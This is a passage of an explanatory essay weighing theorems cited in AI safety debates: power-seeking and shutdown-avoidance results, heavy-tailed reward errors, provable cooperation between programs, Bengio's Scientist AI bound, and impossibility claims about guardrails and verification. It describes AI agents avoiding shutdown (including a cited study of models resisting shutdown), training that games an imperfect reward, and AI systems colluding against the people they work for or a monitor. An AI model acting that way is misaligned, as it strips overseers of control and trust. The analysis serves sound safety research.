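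The login check alone doesn't stop the hospital's model from repeating one user's patient records to another. To prevent this, engineers can also start a fresh copy of the model for each user, with no memory of earlier conversations, and give it only the records that user may see. The model's answer depends only on its parameters, its input and some random numbers. If the maker never trained the model on the hospital's records, none of these contains anything from a record the user may not see, so the answer can't reveal one except by a lucky guess. Computer scientists call this property non-interference. The proof holds for every message, however persuasive, as long as the sender doesn't have someone else's password, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the model's billions of parameters do.

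## Theorems that predict how an AI system will behave

The hospital's login check protects records whatever the model's goals are. Other theorems are about the model's behaviour, and people cite them to argue that advanced AI would resist shutdown, or that a certain kind of training would make it safe. A reader can judge such a theorem by asking whether the proof is correct, whether trained systems meet its assumptions, and whether its conclusion supports the claim it is cited for.

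### Whether most goals favour staying on

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. A small example illustrates the main idea. An AI agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose between two others. Each outcome's reward is drawn at random from the same continuous distribution, so all three are equally likely to have the highest reward. Two of them require staying on, so staying on is optimal in two thirds of draws. If staying on kept 99 outcomes open, it would be optimal in 99% of draws.

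Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the best result an agent can get from there, averaged over random rewards. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of being shut down is 1/2, and the power of having two outcomes to choose from is 2/3.

The general theorem doesn't require a particular distribution over rewards. Any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the outcomes in six orders, and staying on is optimal in four of them. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for a large family of environments. If one choice leaves open a copy of every option that a second choice offers, and more, then at least as many reorderings of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

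The disputes have been about the theorem's assumptions, not its proof. The result depends on how one counts outcomes. If the agent can shut down in three ways that the rewards distinguish (now, tonight, or after saving its work), staying on is optimal for only two fifths of random rewards. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best possible policy and that all reward functions are equally likely, but developers don't choose goals that way. Almost every setting of a language model's parameters produces gibberish, yet trained models write sensible text because training doesn't pick settings at random. If training makes the agent value shutting down on request in 95 runs out of 100 and leaves its goals random in the other five, staying on is optimal in about 3% of runs.

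In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality. They needed only a decision-maker that is retargetable, meaning that reordering the rewards can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. An agent that always picks the worst outcome qualifies, and it too stays on for two thirds of random rewards. The fraction is this high because there are more ways to aim an agent at something that requires staying on than at shutting down, and it doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that shuts down on request whatever its rewards, because that agent isn't retargetable.

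Turner himself came to doubt that the results are of much use for predicting how trained systems behave. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward is a signal that adjusts an agent's parameters during training, and that the agent need not end up with reward as its goal. Levine cites the essay and the experiment in which an agent learned to run right instead of getting the coin, and would consider it an important advance to have a theory that predicts an agent's goals from its training. In 2023 Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, to stop it from misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are relevant to predicting what training produces.

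The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned the conclusion instead. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) he grants that an agent is rational and has random desires, and works out what it would then favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and give it more choices later. He doesn't find a general bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement, and he concludes that the argument supports predictions of catastrophe only weakly. The example with 99 open outcomes shows how staying on can be likely while seizing power is not. If just one of the 99 is seizing control of the hospital's network, staying on is optimal 99% of the time and seizing control only 1%.

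Defenders reply that control differs from other outcomes because it helps an agent reach most of them. In a 2025 analysis, Christian Tarsney finds some truth in this, particularly for an agent with a good chance of getting near-absolute power. But he also finds that the argument may predict little in other cases, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals.

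Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár answered the objection about random goals in 2023. They consider all the goals that fit an agent's training rewards equally well, and assume the agent learns one of them at random. In a new situation, where training never scored the outcomes, the counting argument applies again and the agent will probably avoid shutdown. This argument is better than the original because it takes training into account. But it still treats whatever training left open as random, and nobody can yet predict how a network generalises to new situations.

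*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 theorem among arguments that subgoals such as self-preservation are "near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization". The theorem alone supports a weaker claim. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which some advanced models resisted shutdown when they had tasks left to finish. That study is better evidence about today's models because it requires no assumption about where their goals came from.

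### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Real developers train on a particular reward, usually the score of a second model that imitates human ratings. The score is never quite right, and training that pushes it up may push up the errors instead of the quality. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the original model. The usual distance is the KL divergence, the average over the new model's answers of

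ln(probability under the new model / probability under the original model).

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that this penalty can fail completely. Whether it does depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the score is true quality plus an error, and the original model gives an answer with an error above t with probability q. A new model could behave exactly like the original, except that it draws a share δ of its answers from those with an error above t. Its average score rises by roughly δt or more, and its KL divergence from the original is about δ ln(δ/q). If the error has a heavy tail, with q equal to 1/t², the logarithm grows far more slowly than t. With t at a million and δ at one in 10,000, the average score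 rises by more than 100 and the KL divergence is only 0.0017, so the gain outweighs almost any penalty on KL divergence. The other 9,999 answers in every 10,000 are no better than before. If q is e^(−t) instead, raising the average error by 100 requires a KL divergence of at least 95.

With heavy-tailed errors, some models score arbitrarily high while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful than it. Loosening the penalty does improve the actual quality of the best-scoring model when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

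This theorem has an advantage over the one about power, because researchers can check its main condition on a real system. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that existing reward models gave to text, and adapted an automated search to find the rare strings with extreme scores. The results were consistent with light tails, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards might have heavy-tailed errors, since many quantities in the world do. Even for the models they tested, their measurement can't establish that the tails are light, because a search can't show the shape of a tail beyond the most extreme cases it finds.

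Even with a heavy tail, training may not reach the theoretical optimum, because it would have to find the bad answers first. In the example, the original model gives a bad answer once in a trillion tries, so a training run with a billion answers would probably never produce one to reward.

Light tails aren't enough for safety either. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models against an imperfect reward model and judged the results with a larger one that stood in for the truth. As training went on, the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. In such cases at least one condition of the reassuring half of the theorem must fail. The most likely one is independence, because the answers that a reward model overrates most may well be bad ones.

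The word "catastrophic" is also weaker here than in ordinary use, meaning that all the benefit of the extra training disappears. A hospital assistant that failed this way would be about as useful as the model it was built from. That would not be a disaster unless the rare high-scoring answers happened to be dangerous.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a theorem about cooperation between programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

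The players can also be programs that read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice seems to depend on the other's in a way that would lead both to defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen asked about this case got it wrong at first.

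The FairBots cooperate because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb's theorem is that if a standard system of arithmetic proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ has a proof in the system", then it proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make φ true. The system can verify this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ and therefore φ.

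That version of FairBot may search forever. A real program has to stop, for example after checking every proof of up to k characters. Critch's bounded theorem covers this case. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a function that grows fast enough. If the proof system proves, for all k, that a proof of p(k) with at most f(k) characters would make p(k) true, then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Two FairBots with a large enough k therefore cooperate, even if they aren't copies of each other. An opponent that defects can't exploit them.

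The paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. In July 2026 Levine had one AI model write about 200 pages of open problems overnight and asked another, GPT 5.6 Sol, to audit them. While checking a problem about the theorem, Sol found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July. Levine describes the corrected theorem as requiring "internal domination", which presumably means that the proof system must be able to prove that f grows fast enough. The 2016 statement required only that f grow fast enough. The difference matters because FairBot acts on what the system can prove, and the system can't prove every true statement.

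The main conclusion still held, but the episode shows the risk of relying on a theorem because a journal published it. The gap had been there since the first version, ten years earlier.

### What machine checking settles

Computers can now check such proofs. Levine reports that a version of Critch's theorem, in a purpose-built proof calculus, has been proved in Lean. In November the same group presented a fuller treatment, based on ordinary arithmetic plus an axiom about the two actions, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). This treatment is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it over about two months. Nobody has to trust the agents, because Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, examines every step.

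The work also answers an open problem about how two programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, act when they meet. DupocBot, another name for the bounded FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every value of k.

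Duclaux and colleagues say that a reader who accepts this result still relies on Lean's three standard axioms, an existing library of mathematical logic, and ten definitions of their own. As with any specification, somebody has to read those definitions to check whether they describe the programs people have in mind.

The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus short proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A bug like this doesn't make earlier proofs false, and rerunning them on a corrected version or through a separately written checker would expose any that depended on it. Rerunning proofs takes much less work than having experts reread 159,000 lines.

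Machine checking also can't settle questions that mathematicians haven't answered. One program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. It cooperates with DupocBot, but only because it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and finds none. To predict this, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of at most k characters fails. Whether such a short proof exists is an open question. The checked theorem is therefore that both programs cooperate if the short proof exists, and that DupocBot defects if it doesn't. Two pairings in the group's main simulations of evolving populations depend on the same question, so the researchers ran the simulations under each possible answer. Every sampled population ended in full cooperation under one answer and 95.9% did under the other, so the open question makes little difference in this case.

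It is harder to tell whether any of this describes real AI agents. The theorem holds for k above some threshold, but nobody has worked out that threshold for a standard system, and it could be too large for any computer. Neither people nor other language models can prove much about what a language model with billions of parameters will do. When Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about their opponents, which is more realistic, DupocBot's counterpart could be exploited.

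The conclusion can also support opposite arguments. Levine presents provable cooperation both as a possible way for AI agents to deal honestly with each other and as a danger, since agents might cooperate against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues focus mostly on the danger. If a hospital used one AI system to check another, it would not want the two to cooperate.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

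Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind guaranteed safe AI, now leads work on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain without having goals. In the most ambitious recent theorem, he and his colleagues try to show that training such a predictor is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

The predictor gives the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish observed facts from things people said. For example, "the Earth orbits the Sun" can go in as a fact, but a flat-Earth claim goes in as a record that a certain society made it in 2025. The predictor should then treat human goals and lies as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to copy. Training aims for the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from a broad starting assumption (the prior) and the fixed data. Training must never reward a predictor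 for how its answers affect the world.

Before releasing an answer from the predictor, a guardrail uses the predictor itself to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a stated harm, and it withholds the answer if the rise is too large. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its whole deployment behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of that harm by more than an accepted amount, compared with never answering. If the accepted amount is ln 2, the odds of harm may double.

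The paper contains two safety results, which rest on different assumptions.

| Assumption | Where the argument needs it |
|---|---|
| Every training record is marked as a fact or as something somebody said | Accuracy |
| The true causal model is among those considered, and the data reveal enough about it | Accuracy |
| With enough computing, the predictor approaches the posterior and understands questions as people intend them | Limit result |
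| The posterior itself, behind the guardrail, keeps to the accepted risk | Limit result, and the wider safety argument |
| Nobody chose the prior or the data to steer the outcome | Both results |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training loss | Main theorem |
| Training raises their share at any level by a limited factor | Main theorem |
| Training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers | The reason to expect a small factor |

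According to the limit result, the predictor approaches the posterior as computing grows, and so becomes as safe as the posterior. This is easier to believe than the other result, but it doesn't establish how much computing is enough, and real training stops short of the limit. The argument for it is also only a sketch. The guardrail has a sharp cut-off, so if an answer's true risk is exactly at the threshold, even the smallest error can lead the predictor to release an answer that the posterior would withhold. A safety margin would fix this, and Bengio and colleagues recommend one.

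The main theorem covers every step of training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, when the parameters are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share at any level. Then

probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof takes a few lines and is correct. At each level of loss, the dangerous share is at most C × R, so the average over all levels is too. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion instead, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. The theorem formally assumes only that C is finite.

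The proof doesn't use honesty or the ban on rewarding consequences. It would also hold for a system trained to seek power, if C were large enough. The features that distinguish Scientist AI matter only in the informal arguments that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the assumption about C is granted, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is large, but failing to find any wouldn't show that it is small.

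To suggest how small R might be, they imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments about each, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all of them. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the tiny figure depends almost entirely on that assumption. If a single misconception, such as taking flattery for kindness, caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be one in 100. Treating the errors as independent is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two programs that fail on the same input.

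Bengio and colleagues respond to several objections, including that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. They answer that the data are fixed before training, so training doesn't reward the predictor for influencing the world. If people later record the effects of its answers, those records can enter only the data for a later run. This is a good answer for a single run, but the theorem doesn't cover a sequence of runs in which each predictor helps to shape the data for the next.

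Another objection is that training might by chance produce a hidden planner inside the network, with its own goals. They reply that a planner would still have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, and that such patterns of error are rare among predictors with the same loss. They concede that these patterns could be much less rare if the harmful errors lay in directions where the loss barely changes. Singular learning theory studies these directions, and trained networks have many of them.

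A third concern is that the predictor might contain information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues have it state its reasons in ordinary sentences and assign each a probability, which reveals whatever information it can express in words. They admit this solves only part of the problem. The guardrail also has a gap, because many small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases added, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold. They say somebody must check the total risk separately for each deployment.

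Nobody can yet measure whether a trained system meets the assumptions, because the paper gives requirements for the design rather than a finished algorithm. The theorem also does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by lack of data, or the safety of agents built on the predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect to put any agency in separate code that people can inspect, and to use the predictor as a check on it. The hospital's assistant looks up records and sends messages, so even if its maker rebuilt it around such a predictor, the hospital would still need a separate argument that the part that acts is safe.

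## Theorems that say safety is impossible or too hard to check

People also cite theorems to argue that nobody can make an AI system safe or check whether it is. An impossibility theorem proves that no method in a defined class can meet a defined requirement. The usual mistake is to replace the requirement in the proof with a broader one that sounds the same.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

Suppose the assistant also writes small programs for the hospital's computers. The hospital wants a checker that can read any program and always answer correctly whether it will ever email a patient's record to an outsider. H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that nobody can build one. His theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

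The proof relies on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M in isolation, so that M can't send anything, and then emails a record to an outsider. The new program leaks if M stops and doesn't leak if M runs forever. A perfect leak checker could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's original theorem is about the results that programs return. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version for the actions a program performs, which suits safety better because a program can do harm without returning a result.

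*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tests each even number from 4 up and unlocks a vault if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a checker that could tell whether any program is safe would have to determine whether the conjecture is true, which mathematicians haven't yet done.

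Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as the hospital's login check, or a checker that sometimes rejects harmless programs. For example, the hospital could accept only programs written in a language that has no command for sending anything. This checker would never let a leak through, but it would also reject harmless programs, such as one that emails the canteen menu.

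### Whether alignment is unverifiable

Several recent papers argue from Rice's theorem, or a similar result, that nobody can verify that an advanced AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. Melo, Máximo and colleagues had already replied to this kind of argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), which *Scientific Reports* published in 2025 under a title beginning "Machines that halt". They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but like Tegmark and Omohundro, they want developers to design provable systems, by combining parts that have a proven property in ways that preserve it.

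Melo and colleagues' simplest design adds a judge, a program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model always produces an output and the default always passes the judge's check, everything the system releases passes. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, but a model that runs in a loop as an agent may not, so they would add a counter that forces it to stop.

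A system built this way is useless if it often falls back on the default, and somebody has to write the judge. Nobody can write a complete judge for dangerous medical advice, so the guarantee would cover only what the judge tests. Melo and colleagues also mention checking a finite system on every possible input, but admit this is impractical.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers them by name. He concedes that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle. But he expects a generally intelligent system to rewrite itself, so a useful guarantee would have to cover every finite system it might become. Against such a guarantee, he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. He also uses Rice's theorem to argue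 that no algorithm can decide, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

This argument still depends on the word "every", now applied to changes. A developer doesn't need an algorithm that judges all possible changes. It can require a proof that each change preserves safety, and refuse any change that lacks one. The system can then keep changing, though it will miss some safe improvements that nobody managed to prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita lists this arrangement among the "sacrifices" that his theorems force on engineers. The sacrifice may well be large, but his title makes a stronger claim than that.

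Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that safe machine learning is a contradiction in terms. Engineers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but according to Yao, only someone with the full list could supply the examples needed to teach a model to be safe. That last claim is false. Nobody has a complete list of rules for recognising a cat, but people can label photographs of cats, and networks trained on the labels recognise cats they have never seen. The privacy officer can likewise recognise a leak without being able to list all possible leaks. The argument does show that examples won't guarantee perfect behaviour everywhere.

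Yao also argues that safe systems have zero volume among all possible systems, and compares them to an infinitely thin target. Zero volume alone doesn't make a set hard to reach, though. Fractions have zero volume among the real numbers, and every number a computer ordinarily stores is a fraction.

Pérez-Acle's November 2026 paper is the most careful of the group. In it, a gatekeeper reads AI-written programs and must decide which may run. Every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He considers three rules.

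| Rule | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by running the program until it happens | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer in the end | No | No |

Some violations of the secrecy rule go undetected because the program may stop publishing under one version of the secret, and an observer can't tell whether it has stopped or is just slow. Pérez-Acle also proves that any correct list of rules n bits long leaves out some compliant program of about n bits.

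He says his theorems concern the worst case and give no probability of harm. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. He also proves that a gatekeeper can sometimes do well without judging every program, if it has a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

For example, evidence can't settle in general whether a system obeys a secrecy rule, but the hospital can prove that its assistant does, because the design never gives the model a record that its user may not see.

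### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST announced that one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust" against hostile prompts. Guardrails are the filters and rules that developers put around a model. Help Net Security repeated the claim in an article titled *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). The proof, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), extends Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem.

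Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks. It is infinite, because people can always make a harmful prompt longer. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, consider this statement:

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So T is true for all but finitely many of the blocked prompts.

Suppose somebody could prove T for one of them. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order of length, stop at the first that proves T for some prompt, and print that prompt. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It prints a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction,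 so nobody can prove T for any prompt once n is large enough, even though T is true for infinitely many prompts.

So far this is Chaitin's theorem, and it is correct. But it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that there are "adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". The unprovable truth concerns the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt gets past a filter. The proof even takes its prompts from Γ, which he defines as the prompts the policy blocks.

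A filter that blocks every prompt shows the gap. Γ then contains all prompts and each step of the proof still works, yet no harmful prompt gets through. That filter would be useless, but the hospital could use one that passes only 100 listed questions, each with an approved answer. With this second filter, Γ is still infinite and T is still unprovable, but nothing harmful gets through.

Vassilev might reply that he means filters that also let every acceptable prompt through. That would need a different theorem, and Amer and colleagues, who don't cite him, have proved one about filters on a model's output. If the model can produce every possible text, a filter that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Such an algorithm exists if the policy is a list of banned phrases. If the policy forbids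 programs that would ever perform a harmful action, Rice's theorem rules one out, and every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. The theorem still allows a filter that lets nothing harmful through, as long as it blocks infinitely many harmless texts.

A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them very rarely. For any source of texts and any small probability δ, some finite collection of texts accounts for more than 1 − δ of what the source produces. A filter that passes only the harmless texts in this collection never lets a harmful text through, and it blocks a harmless one with probability below δ. Amer and colleagues therefore stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. This argument doesn't show how to build such a filter, because someone would first have to sort the collection correctly.

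A real model's context window limits the length of its prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev's second theorem covers this case, but its proof also has problems. If each blocked prompt has a short program that prints it, T is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied anyway because nobody can prove T. But he set out to find a true statement that can't be proved, so a false T does not meet that goal.

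If some blocked prompt does need a long program, the argument relies on letting n grow, but the length of the prompts limits how far it can. A program can contain the prompt it prints, so no prompt needs a program much longer than itself. With a context window of a million word fragments, or roughly 32 million bits, T is false for every prompt once n is well above 32 million. A smaller n would fix this as long as the search program is shorter than n, but the repaired theorem would again be about the lengths of programs.

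If there are finitely many possible prompts and the policy settles which are harmful, a guardrail with a complete list of the harmful ones would make no mistakes. The list would be far too long for anyone to write, which is a serious practical obstacle but not a consequence of anything Gödel proved.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Vassilev's work as an inspiration, and his paper has a similar gap. He proves that, for large n, no fixed proof system can prove any statement of the form "this behaviour complies with the policy, and no program of n bits or fewer produces it". From this he infers that some compliant behaviour can't be certified as compliant. But the second half of the statement may be the only part that can't be proved. If the policy permits everything, anyone can prove that any behaviour complies, yet the full statement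 is still unprovable. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each action, for a simple program to check. This is a good idea, but his theorem doesn't support it, since those proofs would need a proof system too.

Vassilev's practical advice should be judged separately from his proof. He wants developers to keep teams searching for new hostile prompts, to update their guardrails against whatever the teams find, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks take more resources than attackers have. The evidence for this is experience, and he cites a large public competition in 2025 in which attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. Static tests are also a poor guide to how a defence will perform against people who adapt to it. The advice would be sound without the proof, and even a flawless proof that every filter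 can be bypassed wouldn't show that updating filters works.

The publicity could still do harm if a hospital concludes from it that all defences are equally certain to fail. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, even when no filter could tell from a program's text whether the program will attempt one. The monitor only has to see every action before it happens and be able to stop it. The login check works this way, so a snooper can't get past it by rewording a request. A hospital that takes Vassilev's advice about limiting damage should probably build that check before it hires a team to patch the filter.

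### What the hallucination theorems count as an error

A model hallucinates when it confidently states something false. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli claimed in the title of a 2024 paper that hallucination is inevitable. But according to Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, they define it as any failure to reproduce exactly the output of a computable function that represents the truth.

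With that definition, the theorem follows from a short argument. The models are in a list that a computer can generate, so both the models and the questions can be numbered. Let the right answer to question k be some text that none of the first k models gives in reply to it. A computer can find this answer by running those models, so the function is computable. Model 7 is then wrong about question 7 and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onward.

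None of this depends on how language models work. As Web Directions points out, a pocket calculator hallucinates by the same definition, and so does a person asked to factorise a long number. A model that answers "I don't know" also hallucinates, because that answer isn't the function's output. Xu and co-authors exclude models that get information about the truth from sources other than training examples, such as a database. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the hospital's assistant, which looks things up in the records.

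Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved something more useful in the same year. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, ones that nobody can work out from other facts, such as the time of a particular patient's appointment. Roughly,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration.

The full theorem subtracts some further terms, which are small if there are many training statements and far more plausible falsehoods than truths.

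Suppose a model learns from a million independent statements about appointments, and 200,000 of them mention an appointment that appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the others mention its appointment, so about 20% of new statements from the same source should also be about appointments the model has never seen. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, has to produce unseen appointments about that often. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are many more false ones, so nearly all the unseen appointments it produces will be false. If the model's miscalibration is 5 percentage points, at least about 15% of its statements will still be false.

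Unlike the theorem of Xu and co-authors, this one gives a rate that somebody could compare with a real model's. The result depends on the model being well calibrated. A model that only repeats appointments from its training data, or always declines to answer, makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Vempala gives this condition as his reason when he tells Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* that hallucinations are inevitable "because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset".

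Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but in 2025 Kalai, Vempala and colleagues argued, in work since published in *Nature*, that the usual tests discourage this. Nearly all of them give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average, so a model trained to score well will guess. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which tell the model how its answers will be scored. A rubric might subtract 3 points for a wrong answer and still give 0 for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. This removes the reward for bluffing, but it helps only as far as the model can judge its own chances of being right.

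In 2025, Suzuki and colleagues replied to claims that hallucination is inevitable by arguing that it can be made statistically negligible, even if no model avoids it altogether. If only one question in a million is longer than 10,000 words, and a system answers all the shorter ones correctly, it may be wrong about infinitely many questions but will err on at most one in a million of those it is asked. This is a good reply to Xu and co-authors, whose theorem doesn't take into account how often each question is asked. It works less well against Kalai and Vempala, because their bound is already a rate. That bound shrinks only if new data keep repeating old facts. This doesn't happen with facts such as hospital appointments, because new ones are made every day, so the remedy is to look them up.

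Hector Zenil proved in 2026 that a model trained on its own output degrades if the share of fresh outside data falls towards zero, a condition that headlines again leave out. As a toy example of why the condition matters, suppose each round of training adds an error of 0.01, and fresh data remove a share α of the error accumulated before. If α stays at 10%, the error settles at 0.01/α, or 0.1, but if α falls towards zero fast enough, the error grows without limit. Web Directions quotes Zenil as calling his result "conditional rather than universal" and as exempting systems that an outside check corrects, such as a program that verifies proofs.

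### Hardness that rested on a conjecture

Many claims that AI is too hard to check depend on conditional hardness, a proof that a problem needs much computation if some unproved conjecture holds. For 25 years, two of the most popular conjectures concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list. A typical condition is "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is on, or switch 8 is off". Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. A strong form added that δ gets as close to 1 as you like as the conditions are allowed to involve more switches.

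Both forms of the exponential time hypothesis are false. Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI released an AI's refutation with a machine-checked proof in October 2026, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), built on an algorithm that a Claude model had found without human input. The strong form implies the ordinary one, so refuting the ordinary form also refuted the strong form.

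Results about AI fare differently depending on what they assumed.

| Result | What its proof assumes | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| No checker decides a behaviour for all programs (Rice) | No conjecture | Stands |
| A checker that is always right about a program's first T steps sometimes needs nearly T steps itself (Pérez-Acle) | No conjecture | Stands |
| Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard | No conjecture | Stands |
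| Verifying them takes exponential time in the worst case | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
| Attention takes nearly quadratic time | Strong form | Lost its support |

Attention is the step in which a language model compares each word of a text with the others. For n words this takes about n² comparisons, so long texts take a lot of computation to process or monitor. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved that, if the strong hypothesis holds, no method can approximate attention closely in much less than n² steps once the numbers involved are large enough.

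A search for pairs links the two problems. One splits a puzzle's n switches into two halves, each with N = 2^(n/2) settings, and notes which conditions each setting fails to meet. The puzzle has a solution if some setting from the first half and some setting from the second have no failed condition in common. Comparing all pairs takes N² = 2ⁿ steps. Fast attention would provide a much faster way to find such a pair, and would therefore solve the puzzle in far fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

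Faster methods for such puzzles now exist, so this argument no longer gives a reason to think that finding pairs is slow. It doesn't provide a fast way to find them either, because it shows only that fast attention would make puzzle-solving fast, not the reverse. Whether attention needs about n² steps is open again.

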